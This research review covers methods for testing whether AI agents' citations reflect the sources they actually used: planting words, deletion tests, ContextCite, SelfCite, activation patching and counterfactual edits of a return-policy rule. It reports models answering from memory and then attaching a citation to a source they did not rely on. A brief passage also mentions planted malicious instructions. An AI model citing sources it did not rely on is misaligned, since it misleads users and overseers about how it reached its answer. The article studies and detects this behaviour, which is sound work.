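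The dispute matters less for the shop than for the theory, because a link to the gift card article is useless to the headphones customer whether the agent was obeying or post-rationalizing. The shop could also avoid much of the ambiguity by planting a complete sentence about something else, such as "Gift card orders can be cancelled within 21 days of delivery," which contains the right words but can't support an answer about headphones. Real help centres contain many such near matches, so the test would resemble a mistake the agent could make in ordinary use.

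### Penalizing citations that follow the words

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training. After the model has answered a question, the training program would plant some of the answer's words in an uncited passage and run the model again. If the citation moved to that passage, the program would lower the reward. The test costs little because it needs no judging model, and Khan and Bhuyan ran their own experiments on free computing services.

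They have not tried the penalty, and it could have side effects. They always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn to discount the ends of passages instead of learning to cite what it used. Such a support agent could miss the exceptions at the end of a help article. The penalty would also miss a model that answers from memory but never changes its citation. And where the model was only following instructions, the penalty would punish it for that.

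Other researchers have tried rewarding the use of evidence more directly. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final answer allows shortcuts and lucky guesses. Its method also rewards well-grounded, connected evidence, but only when the final answer is correct. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) describes a method that rewards a search agent's steps when they depend on the retrieved evidence, and reports less reliance on prior knowledge across seven benchmarks. Rewarding that dependence comes closer to the causal part of a faithful citation, which is that the source influenced the answer. But an agent trained this way could still use one article and link to another, so its developers would need to test the links separately.

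### Changing layout, order and labels

The obedience objection arises because planting puts words in a passage that does not support the answer. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, avoided it by using pairs of documents that support the same fact, so citing either would be correct. They had an agent running on GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions by searching the web, and saved its conversations. They then changed one document's layout or the order of the two documents, and had the model write only the final answer again. A human reviewer confirmed that both documents supported the same fact in 103 of the 113 pairs tested.

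Selvam and Ghosh turned a document's prose into a list, with one sentence per line and every word in its original order. This made the model 6.7 percentage points more likely to cite the document (95% interval 1.1 to 12.4). But in a subset of 30 groups of questions, the list had made a citation 1.7 points less likely, and when they generated the answers for that subset again, it made one 8.3 points less likely. Changing the layout can apparently shift citations in a particular conversation, but there is no good evidence that lists attract citations in general.

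Selvam and Ghosh tested a larger change and found a clearer effect. They had a language model write two versions of each document with the same facts and similar length, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84). The wording of the two versions also differed somewhat, so layout may not be the only cause. It remained unclear whether the model became more likely to cite the document at all, since the estimated increase was 4.5 points with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4.

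One pair was two US State Department pages, both saying that some countries require a passport to be valid for six months beyond the trip. The model cited one page three or four times per answer when that page had headings and lists, and never when it was in prose. The model cited the other page every time.

Some of this movement is chance. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers with nothing changed, whether the model cited the document changed in 15% of them. A company that runs each version of a test only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the change it is testing.

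The evidence conflicts on whether the order of documents affects which ones the agent cites. In Selvam and Ghosh's searches, the agent cited 85% of the documents that first appeared at the top of the results and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But search engines put better pages first, so the difference may be due to quality rather than order. Swapping the two documents in a pair changed the chance of a citation by only 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment and had no effect in a second set of pairs.

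Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, found almost the reverse. In each of 252,000 trials across six models, they gave a model two versions of a product review and recorded which one it cited first. Being listed first raised a version's odds of being cited first more than a thousandfold in every model, while changes to formatting alone made little difference. The two versions were nearly interchangeable, and about 86% of the answers contained only one link, so the models may have used order to break ties. By contrast, Selvam and Ghosh's agent chose among a dozen or so real pages and typically gave 29 citations per answer.

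Labels can also matter. Vishwakarma and colleagues found that all six models preferred a source dated 2026 to one dated 2019. This preference is sensible where policies change, but a recent date is little evidence that an article is current if staff updated it only to fix a typo. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding information about who wrote each document changed the quality of three models' citations by 3 to 18%, and that the models favoured documents labelled as written by people.

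None of these experiments establishes which document the model relied on. If a list makes a fact easier to find, the model may have taken the fact from the list, and the change in citation would then be justified. Selvam and Ghosh therefore describe their outcome as visible credit, not reliance. A short support reply with a single link is probably more like the two-review trials than like long answers from web search. If the shop's electronics article and its terms of sale both give the 21-day limit, the link the customer sees may depend on which one the search listed first.

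## Experiments that remove a source, and measurements inside the model

A more direct way to test whether an agent relied on a help article is to remove the article from its input and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the article affected it. Researchers call this leave-one-out testing, and several newer methods build on it. All of these methods are less reliable when the agent could have found the same fact elsewhere. A few researchers have instead examined the processes inside the model that determine whether it cites a source.

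### Deleting one passage at a time

The tester saves the complete input for one question, including the retrieved passages. She deletes one passage, changes nothing else and has the model answer again. Then she puts that passage back and deletes the next one. The agent must not repeat its search between runs, because it might replace the deleted passage with another that contains the same rule.

Comparing only the written answers can miss an effect of removing an article. The model may still write "21 days" but give it a much lower probability, which the tester can measure if the software gives access to the model's probabilities. Suppose the shop's search returned three articles and the model has just written "You can return the headphones within". The table gives invented probabilities for the number that comes next.

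| Articles in the input | "21" | "30" | Anything else | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 90% | 8% | 2% | |
| Without returning electronics | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.15 |
| Without refunds | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0.002 |
| Without gift cards | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 |

The divergence measures how far the probabilities moved. *ProvenAI* adopts it as the ideal measure of a passage's influence:

Influence = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

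P(x) is the probability of a continuation x with all the passages in the input, and Q(x) is its probability after the deletion. The sum covers every possible continuation. For the electronics article, the sum is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.70) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) = 1.35 − 0.17 − 0.03 = 1.15.

The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely. An old article giving 30 days would also score above zero if it had made "21" less likely. The tester can find the direction by comparing the probability of the original answer with and without the passage. Removing the electronics article lowers the log probability of "21" by ln(0.90/0.20), or 1.50.

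An unchanged answer is weak evidence that a passage had no influence. *ProvenAI* gives the example of a model that assigns two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, which become 60% and 40% after a deletion. If the model always writes its most probable word, it writes the same word both times, although the divergence between the two distributions is 0.23 (the paper's figure of 0.092 is an arithmetic slip). A changed answer is better evidence that the passage had an influence. Suppose the same model had given at least 90% to its original word at the point where the two answers first differ. The deletion must have lowered that word's probability to 50% or less, which implies a divergence of at least 0.32.

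Companies often tell support agents to answer only from help articles, which makes these experiments harder to interpret. Without the electronics article, the shop's agent may reply that it can't find the return period. The article then counts as influential because the answer changed. But the agent may have taken the return period in its original answer from memory and needed the article only to satisfy its instructions.

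### ProvenAI's single worked case

The software that *ProvenAI* used to run its model did not give access to probabilities, so the study scored visible changes instead. The change in the answer's words makes up 80% of a document's score, and the change in the set of cited documents makes up 20%. A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the two outputs had nothing in common. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, subject to a minimum. Whether the model cited the document then determines the verdict:

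| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

"Hallucinated citation" is a misleading name, since the document exists and may fully support the answer.

In the worked case, a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly identified both as American and cited the two right documents, so an audit of the finished answer would have found no fault. The study then deleted each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. One cited document was rated "used", while the other fell below the threshold. Of the eight uncited documents, seven were rated influential and one was rated as having low influence. *ProvenAI* suggests that passages about other American filmmakers may have made the model's answer more stable.

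That is possible, but the average score across the ten documents was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest-scoring document must have scored at least 0.65. The supposedly weak source was therefore weak only compared with the others. Removing almost any document changed nearly everything the score measures, which may reflect rewording more than a change in what the answer was based on.

The case also doesn't show how often this happens. *ProvenAI* ran its system on 7,405 questions but turned deletion off for the full run, because testing ten documents takes about 11 runs per question. Its results list an average influence of zero only because the full run didn't measure influence.

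### Checking that the deletion itself isn't the cause

Deleting any passage shortens the input and moves the remaining passages, which could change the answer even if the deleted text was irrelevant. Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, controlled for this by also deleting a different passage of similar length. They used 64 questions about Wikipedia tables, each with a linked passage that contained the answer, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answer each question three times for each version of the input.

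Deleting the linked passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points (95% interval 68.8 to 85.4). For 59 of the questions, Vohra and colleagues found a suitable passage to delete as a control. On those questions, the model was right in 96.0% of runs without the control passage and 14.7% without the linked one. Deleting the control passage caused no clear loss compared with the full input, which scored 4 points lower, perhaps because more of the full-input calls failed and failures were counted as wrong answers.

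The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary questions, because Vohra and colleagues chose all 64 cases from earlier runs in which the model had been right with the linked passage and wrong without it. That choice tends to exclude questions the model could answer from memory or from another passage, where the effect of deletion is hardest to interpret. In a wider set of earlier results, accuracy was about 29 to 31 points higher when the linked passage was present, but the inputs differed in other ways too. The study measured answers and did not test citations.

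The shop could use the same control. In a separate test, it could delete an unrelated article of similar length instead of the electronics article, and it could run each version several times.

### Random deletions and a linear fit

Leave-one-out testing needs a separate run for every source, which becomes expensive if the tester wants to score individual sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a method that deletes many sources at once. Each source has a 50% chance of deletion in each run. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software calculates how probable the original statement would have been with the remaining sources, and repeats this for, say, 32 random selections. It then looks for weights that predict the results:

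ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

The left side is the probability p of the statement, converted to log odds so that it can take any value. Each v is 1 if that source was present and 0 if it was deleted, b is a constant, and each weight w is the source's influence score. In the example of the three articles, deleting the electronics article lowers the log odds of "21" from 2.20 to −1.39, so its weight would be about 3.6. The refunds article's weight would be about 0.2.

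The fitting procedure sets a source's weight to zero unless the source helps the prediction. Usually only a few sources matter for any one statement, so the procedure needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two open models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Removing the sentences ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as removing those picked by rival methods. When they planted malicious instructions in the input, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. So it seems reliable when one passage clearly controls the output.

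For a support agent, the sources could include the system prompt and the customer record as well as the articles. In the refused camera case, the note about frequent returns should get a high score even though the agent cited only the 21-day limit.

The method can also miss influence that passes through the reply itself. Suppose the agent writes "The limit is 21 days. You have until 24 June." When the software scores the second sentence, the first stays in the reply, so deleting the returns article may hardly affect the date. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a similar example with a birth year and an age. They also point out that an article can support a statement and still score low because the model can produce the fact without it. But a low score isn't a reliable sign that an answer came from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores detected such answers only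 weakly, and that ContextCite did no better than chance on the one model they tested it on.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Deletion can also help a model choose what to cite. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by deleting the cited text and then by deleting everything else:

Necessity = ln P(statement, all text) − ln P(statement, all text except the cited part)

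Sufficiency = ln P(statement, only the cited part) − ln P(statement, all text)

If the agent cites the electronics article for "21 days", necessity is 1.50, as calculated above. If that article alone still gives "21" a probability of 90%, sufficiency is 0, which is a good result because removing the other articles did not lower the probability. The total is 1.50. If the agent cites the gift card article instead, necessity is 0. With only that article in the input, the probability of "21" might fall to 20%, which would make both sufficiency and the total −1.50.

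Chuang and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters write an answer and then propose ten possible citations for each statement. Keeping the citation with the highest total raised the model's citation score from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Training the model on these choices and selecting again raised the score to 79.1. A model can therefore choose a citation after writing the answer and still base the choice on what affected its own probabilities, rather than on which text looks similar.

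The improvement is in correctness, though. The score combines precision and recall, based on GPT-4o's grades of whether the cited sentences supported each statement. Choosing text that influenced the model seems to produce citations that support its statements more often, but the score doesn't measure how many of the new citations were faithful.

### When two articles contain the same rule

Suppose the shop's terms of sale also give the 21-day limit, and the search returns them along with the electronics article. The model gives "21" a probability of 90% if the input contains at least one of the two texts, and 20% if it contains neither. Deleting either text alone leaves the probability at 90%, because the other still gives the limit. Leave-one-out testing therefore gives both texts a score of zero, although the answer depends heavily on having at least one of them.

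ContextCite does somewhat better here. It averages over random deletions and gives each text a weight of about 1.8, half of what the electronics article would get alone. A tester who didn't know about the duplicate might think each text had a moderate influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest checking its predictions against a few deletions left out of the fit.

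The SelfCite score has a different problem, which is that it favours citing every copy of a text. Citing either text alone earns a total of 0, while citing both earns 1.50. Chuang and colleagues limit the length of citations and adjust their training data to stop the model from simply citing more. Without that adjustment, citation precision on one dataset fell from 82.3% to 62.9%.

This kind of duplication is common. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions for which a search had collected 15 candidate passages or images. For 52% of the questions, at least two candidates supported the same fact needed for the answer. Help centres may well be similar, since companies often repeat a rule in their terms,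 help articles and order emails.

Yuan and colleagues also tested how much repeated facts affect deletion tests. They gave models six pages of a long document in which a fact appeared more than once, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. In one run they then hid the fact only where the benchmark had marked it as evidence, and in another they hid every copy they knew of.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the marked evidence hidden | Still correct with all known copies hidden |
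|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Between 41 and 56% of the answers survived when only the marked evidence was hidden but failed when all the copies were hidden. In these cases, a test of one location would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the document. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues selected facts with copies, so these percentages don't apply to questions in general. Some answers survived both tests because the value was still visible in a figure or logo, which helps explain the 53% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

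They also ran ContextCite on the text-only model. When a fact had copies, the passage marked as evidence received about a third of the score that such a passage received when it was the only source. All the copies together received about as much as a single source would have. The two 21-day texts in the example share the credit in roughly the same way.

Another approach is to calculate each passage's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the passages could be added. The electronics article raises the probability of "21" if it is added before the terms of sale and has no effect if it is added after, so each text gets half the credit. Three passages have eight possible combinations, but ten have 1,024, so exact calculation is practical only for small sets. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out scoring for deciding which text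 to keep in a model's input. It reports that leave-one-out scoring is faster but less robust when supporting sentences are duplicated.

The shop could more simply delete all the copies together, but it would need to find them first, including versions worded as "three weeks". Yuan and colleagues had a model search for copies. Hiding what it found reduced the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models, but the search missed almost half of the pages with copies.

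Deleting every copy of the rule shows whether the answer depends on the rule being somewhere in the input, but not which copy the agent read. That may not matter while the copies agree. If staff change the limit in the electronics article and forget to update the terms of sale, though, the shop will want to know which one its agent follows.

### Copying activity from one run to another

Deletion experiments don't use the model's internal calculations. Researchers with access to those calculations can study which parts of the model affect whether it cites a source. A company that rents a closed model usually can't do this, so the evidence comes from small open models.

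A language model processes text in layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). Each layer updates the numbers that represent what the model has computed at each word. Attention heads carry information between words, and feed-forward blocks process the information at each word and appear to store much of the model's memory. The numbers these components produce are called activations.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and records the activations from each run. She then repeats the second run, replacing one component's activations with those from the first. If the model now behaves as it did in the first run, that component carries information that affects the behaviour.

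Van Dort and Heuss used this method to study when Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. In one run, the model received a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", with a question about Uganda's capital. In the other, it received an unrelated sentence of the same form. The instructions told it to cite the document only if it used it. After the model's answer, they compared the scores it gave to an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and to a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They measured the effect of each patch as:

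Effect = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

If the preference for a bracket is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises the −2 to 1 restores half of the difference, so its effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5.

No single component determined whether the model cited. A feed-forward block in the first layer processed the name "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried a signal from there to the same name in the question. The question was worded identically in both runs, but replacing the activations at that word was enough to restore or prevent the citation. Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contributed. Disrupting one attention head there removed more than 60% of the citation effect, yet restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30%. The model seems to need several conditions to hold before it cites, which would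 explain why disrupting a head had a larger effect than restoring one.

The agent might therefore cite an article that mentions headphones because the question also mentions them, even if the agent got the return period from elsewhere. Van Dort and Heuss did not test near matches of this kind.

### Whether citing is separate from answering

If the model cited a document because its answer came from that document, the activations at the answer itself ("Kampala") should strongly affect the citation. Van Dort and Heuss found that these activations were not among the most decisive, so they think citing can run in parallel to answering. However, they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how many components the two processes share.

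They also strengthened or weakened the components they had found, by multiplying their outputs:

| Problem | Outputs multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 1.2 | More than 90% recovered |
| Spurious citations | 0.6 | 9 of 13 suppressed |
| Questions that need several documents | 1.3 | Correct answers with exactly the required citations rose from 4 to 124 of 6,808 |

Thirteen spurious citations are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and suppressing them made the answers slightly less accurate. Strengthening the components across the full set of simple questions made the model cite irrelevant documents slightly more often. The components therefore affect how readily the model cites in general more than they separate good citations from bad ones.

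On the questions that need several documents, strengthening the components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which would be surprising if citing and answering were entirely separate. The components may contribute to both, or the stronger setting may have changed how the model worded its answers. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about the apparent separation.

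Van Dort and Heuss found these components in one model, using questions built on a single template. Their measure also compares only two possible next tokens, so a component that seems to make a citation more likely may only make the end of the sentence less likely. Patching shows which components matter, but not the routes by which they pass information to each other. Those routes could be different in a support reply with a system prompt, a customer record and several overlapping articles.

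### Reading the model's activity at the citation

A monitor could read the model's activations as it cites, without changing them, and flag suspicious citations. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) tried this in *FACTUM* on long reports written by two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They measured how closely the activations at the citation matched those of the source text the model was attending to, and how much attention went to the very start of the input. They also measured the size of the feed-forward updates and whether these pointed in the same direction as the attention updates. Classifiers trained on these measurements detected bad citations better than existing methods.

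Correct citations tended to come with larger feed-forward updates. Earlier researchers had treated strong activity from memory as a warning sign, but Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model may be using its memory to confirm what it has read.

Post-rationalization could produce the same pattern. Dassen and colleagues counted a citation as correct if a larger Llama model judged that the source supported the claim, but they didn't test whether the source had influenced the answer. If the model answered from memory and then attached a supporting article, the citation would count as correct, and the model would probably show strong memory activity too.

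## Experiments that change the fact in the source

If the agent still answers "21 days" after the tester deletes an article, the basis of the answer remains unclear. Counterfactual substitution, in which the tester changes the number in the article, asks the question again and checks which number the agent gives, produces a clearer result. Shayne Longpre and colleagues introduced the method for question answering in 2021, and Abbas and colleagues adapted it to answers with citations.

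### Changing 21 days to 17

The shop first copies its knowledge base so no customer sees the edited text. The tester then changes 21 days to 17 everywhere in the saved input for the headphones question, including the electronics article, the terms of sale, the system prompt and any old conversation the search returned. Nothing else changes, and the model answers again.

| New answer | Likely basis |
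|---|---|
| 17 days | The edited text |
| 21 days | Model memory, or a copy of the rule that the tester missed |
| 30 days | The general custom, though the standard method discards this result |
| Both 17 and 21 days | Unclear |

The number 17 works better than 14 or 30, which the agent might guess because they are common return periods. Editing all the copies together also avoids the problem of duplicate texts in deletion tests. But a reply of "17 days" doesn't show which copy the model read. To find out, the tester could put 17 in the article and 19 in the terms of sale, but the model would then have conflicting documents.

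A complete edit takes some care because the rule may also appear as "three weeks", or in an example such as "if your parcel arrives on 1 March, you can return it until 22 March". The customer's record may hold a return deadline that the shop's software calculated from the real limit. Automatically replacing every "21" would miss all of these and corrupt some phone numbers and dates.

### Six open models on encyclopedia questions

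Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, with five retrieved passages per question. The researchers looked for a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one, usually shifting years by 18 to 40, and ran the model again.

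About 70% of the answers contained a number that could be edited in the source. Between 19 and 24% of the tests on these answers gave no clear result, usually because the new answer contained neither the original number nor the edited one. The table covers the remaining tests.

| Model | Decided answers | From memory | Share from memory (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% (0.6 to 2.6) |
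| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% (4.5 to 9.3) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% (6.1 to 11.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% (6.0 to 11.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% (10.4 to 16.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% (12.6 to 19.4) |

Within the Qwen family, the share rises with model size, although the 3B and 7B models hardly differ. Llama's share is almost twice that of the Qwen model nearest to it in size, so training seems to matter at least as much as size.

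Small models may answer from memory less often because they remember less. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) asked models of various sizes for facts without showing them any document. For some kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company, the small models rarely or never produced the right answer. They still tended to give the right answer a higher probability than a random wrong one, so they may have partly learned these facts, but not well enough to produce them.

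The share also depends on how far the new number is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved years by 2 to 5, the 7B model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases and the 14B model in 8.5%. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, the figures were 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, and the researchers accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. Even so, the 7B model accepted some strange dates, writing for example that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, the year given in the edited passages. For the shop, 17 days is a reasonable test value, while 300 would mostly test whether the agent notices nonsense.

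The 7B model's share rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four, while the number of retrieved passages made no clear difference. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite, which gives it more citable claims to get wrong. That would explain a larger number of such claims but not a larger share, so the cause is still unclear. The model's share was lower on two other question sets, at 4.5% and 2.4%, but those figures are based on four and three answers, respectively.

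In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, answers from memory had citations about as often as answers that followed the passages (89 to 100%, compared with 93 to 98%). Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, for example, the 7B model wrote 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited passages gave 1866. When these four models did follow the passages, the citation led to a passage containing the number in 86 to 99.5% of cases. The two smallest models cited much less often, whether they answered from memory or from the passages.

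These results do not contradict the 57% that Wallat and colleagues measured by planting words. Their experiment tested where the citation goes, while substitution tests whether the answer depends on the passages.

### The numbers left in the titles

In the first version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of each passage but not its title, and the measured shares were about twice as high. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the method counted this as an answer from memory.

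Human checkers found the mistake. They disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 answers, and 15 of those disagreements came from this mistake. Depending on the test, the original number was still visible in a title or the question for 31 to 95% of the answers supposedly given from memory. The researchers then edited the titles too, and dropped every case in which the question contained the number.

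| Model | Question set | Corrected share | Share first measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% |

Before the correction, the shares looked similar across question sets, which the researchers took for a stable finding. A help centre has even more places where the old number could remain, such as link addresses, image captions and the names of saved replies. Any number left there would make the shop's agent seem to rely on memory more than it does.

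### Answers that repeat the false number and object to it

Qwen2.5-14B often responded in a way the method had not allowed for. When it was asked what year the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the passages' false year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, a quarter of its records, it reported the edited number but also gave the original and objected to the source. Llama did this five times, the 7B Qwen model once, and the smaller ones never.

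In about four fifths of the cases, the false year was an ordinary one that conflicted only with the model's background knowledge, so impossible dates explain only a small part of the objections. Objections also became more frequent as the false numbers moved further from the true ones, rising from 43 cases to 140 and then 193.

Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the passages because they state the edited number. If they were left out, the share of answers the 14B model gave from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%. A support agent that behaved this way would tell the customer that the article gives 17 days but the limit is probably 21. The customer wouldn't know which to believe, though the shop would learn that the article needs checking.

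Answers that repeat the false number while objecting to it also account for most of the disagreement in a second round of human checks. Three graduate students, none of them an author, each judged 120 answers from the 14B model without seeing the automatic labels. Individually they agreed with the labels on 77 to 82% of answers, and their majority verdict agreed on 83%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for the majority. In 18 of the majority's 20 disagreements with the labels, the students thought an answer labeled as coming from the passages had come from memory. Fifteen of those 18 answers repeated the false number while objecting to it. If the students are right, the method misses some answers from memory. Nobody has checked the labels for the other five models.

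### Ten ways to detect an answer from memory

A company can't edit its articles and rerun the model for every reply it sends. Abbas and colleagues therefore used their labels to test ten detectors that don't need a second answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Detector | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence at the number | How far the model's probabilities move without the passages | 0.79 |
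| Change in entropy at the number | How much less certain the model is without the passages | 0.79 |
| ConSens | How much less predictable the answer is without the passages | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited passage alone is enough | 0.67 |
| Sentence likelihood | How much less probable the sentence is without the passages | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out, total of all drops | The effect of deleting passages one at a time | 0.62 |
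| Leave-one-out, largest drop | The effect of the most important deletion | 0.61 |
| Necessity | The effect of deleting the cited passage | 0.59 |
| Entailment check | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin | The margin by which the model favours memory or evidence | 0.46 |

Entailment checks did no better than chance, and three further classifiers did little better. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. This explanation fits ordinary use but not this experiment, where the edit had removed the original number from every passage. The 7B model gave 35 answers from memory, and in each case the cited passage did not contain the number in the answer. The classifier failed to detect this plain contradiction and gave these answers a higher average support score (0.33) than answers that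 followed the passages (0.21). A more careful judge would probably have caught these cases, but not the ordinary ones in which the article and the model's memory agree.

TrustMargin also failed. Abbas and colleagues group it with entailment checks as a measure of support or preference, neither of which depends much on where an answer came from.

Deletion scores were above chance but low. Removing a passage takes away support for every possible number, so the model never has to choose between two numbers. ContextCite scored 0.51 even with 64 random deletions per claim. It is not in the table because it was tried only on the 7B model.

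The best detectors compare the model's probabilities at the number with and without the passages. A typical sentence has about a dozen tokens and only one carries the disputed fact, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the signal. Measuring at the number gave a higher AUROC than measuring over the sentence for all six models, and the difference was statistically significant for three.

Entropy measures how widely a model's probabilities are spread:

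Entropy = −Σ P(x) × ln P(x)

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next word and grows as more words become likely. If the shop's agent, with the articles in its input, gives "21" a probability of 90%, "30" 8% and "14" 2%, the entropy is 0.38. The table shows three invented cases of what the same model might do without any articles.

| Probabilities without the articles | Entropy | Rise |
|---|---|---|
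| "21" 85%, "30" 10%, "14" 5% | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| "30" 50%, "14" 25%, "28" 15%, "21" 10% | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| "30" 85%, "14" 10%, "21" 5% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

In the top row, the model has memorised the shop's limit, and the small rise in entropy correctly suggests that it could have answered from memory. In the middle row, its training favours no particular limit, and the large rise points to the articles. The bottom row shows a weakness of entropy that matters for company rules. The model's training strongly favours the customary 30 days, so only the articles can have led it to write "21". Yet entropy rises no more than in the top row, because it measures how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which word they favour. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two sets of probabilities word by word, so it would detect the change from "30" to "21". The two detectors did equally well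 on encyclopedia questions, but the divergence is the better choice for a shop with an unusual rule.

### Why the best detector is not good enough to use

A company would get an AUROC below 0.79, because the researchers told the detector which number to examine. In real use it would have to examine every number in the reply and report the most suspicious one. When Abbas and colleagues tried this with the 7B model, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The detector also needs the model's probabilities, which closed models often don't provide.

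A more basic problem is that the detector measures whether the model could have produced a claim from memory, rather than whether it did. Of the 220 claims that the 7B model could produce without any passage, only 13% came from memory in the substitution test, compared with 3% of the 205 claims it couldn't produce alone. Claims that the model can produce alone are therefore more likely to come from memory, but most don't. Among these claims, the detector's AUROC was only 0.65.

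Most answers do follow the passages, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces many more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose that 8% of the shop's answers come from memory, and that a detector catches 70% of these but also flags 25% of the others. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.8 could perform like this. For 1,000 answers, the result would be:

| Basis of the answer | Answers | Flagged |
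|---|---|---|
| Model memory | 80 | 56 |
| The articles | 920 | 230 |
| Total | 1,000 | 286 |

About four in five of the flags (230 of 286) are wrong. The detector would need a false alarm rate of about 6% or less for at least half of its flags to be right at the same catch rate.

Whether flagging is worthwhile depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose the shop adds a warning to each flagged answer that it may not be based on the linked article. A correct warning removes a false impression, and a wrong one creates one. If overlooking an answer from memory does c times as much harm as a wrong warning, the benefit is:

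Gain = number of flags × (precision × (1 + c) − 1)

Precision is the share of flags that are right. The gain is positive only if precision exceeds 1 / (1 + c), which is 50% when both errors do equal harm. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found was 45%, on the 14B model, so by the 50% threshold flagging made the citations less honest overall on every model. In the shop's example, precision is 20%, so flagging helps only if a miss is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong warning.

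Such a ratio could be reasonable, since a wrong warning only prompts the customer to check a sound link. But even when the researchers weighted a miss three times as heavily as a wrong warning, flagging cut the weighted error total by 32% for the 14B model and by at most 7% for the others. When they weighted a miss five times as heavily, the largest reduction was 46%, again for the 14B model, and it required flagging 35% of all claims.

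The detector might still help the shop choose which answers to retest with an edited article. In the example, about one in five flagged answers comes from memory, compared with one in 12 or 13 in a random sample.

### The conflict that the edit creates

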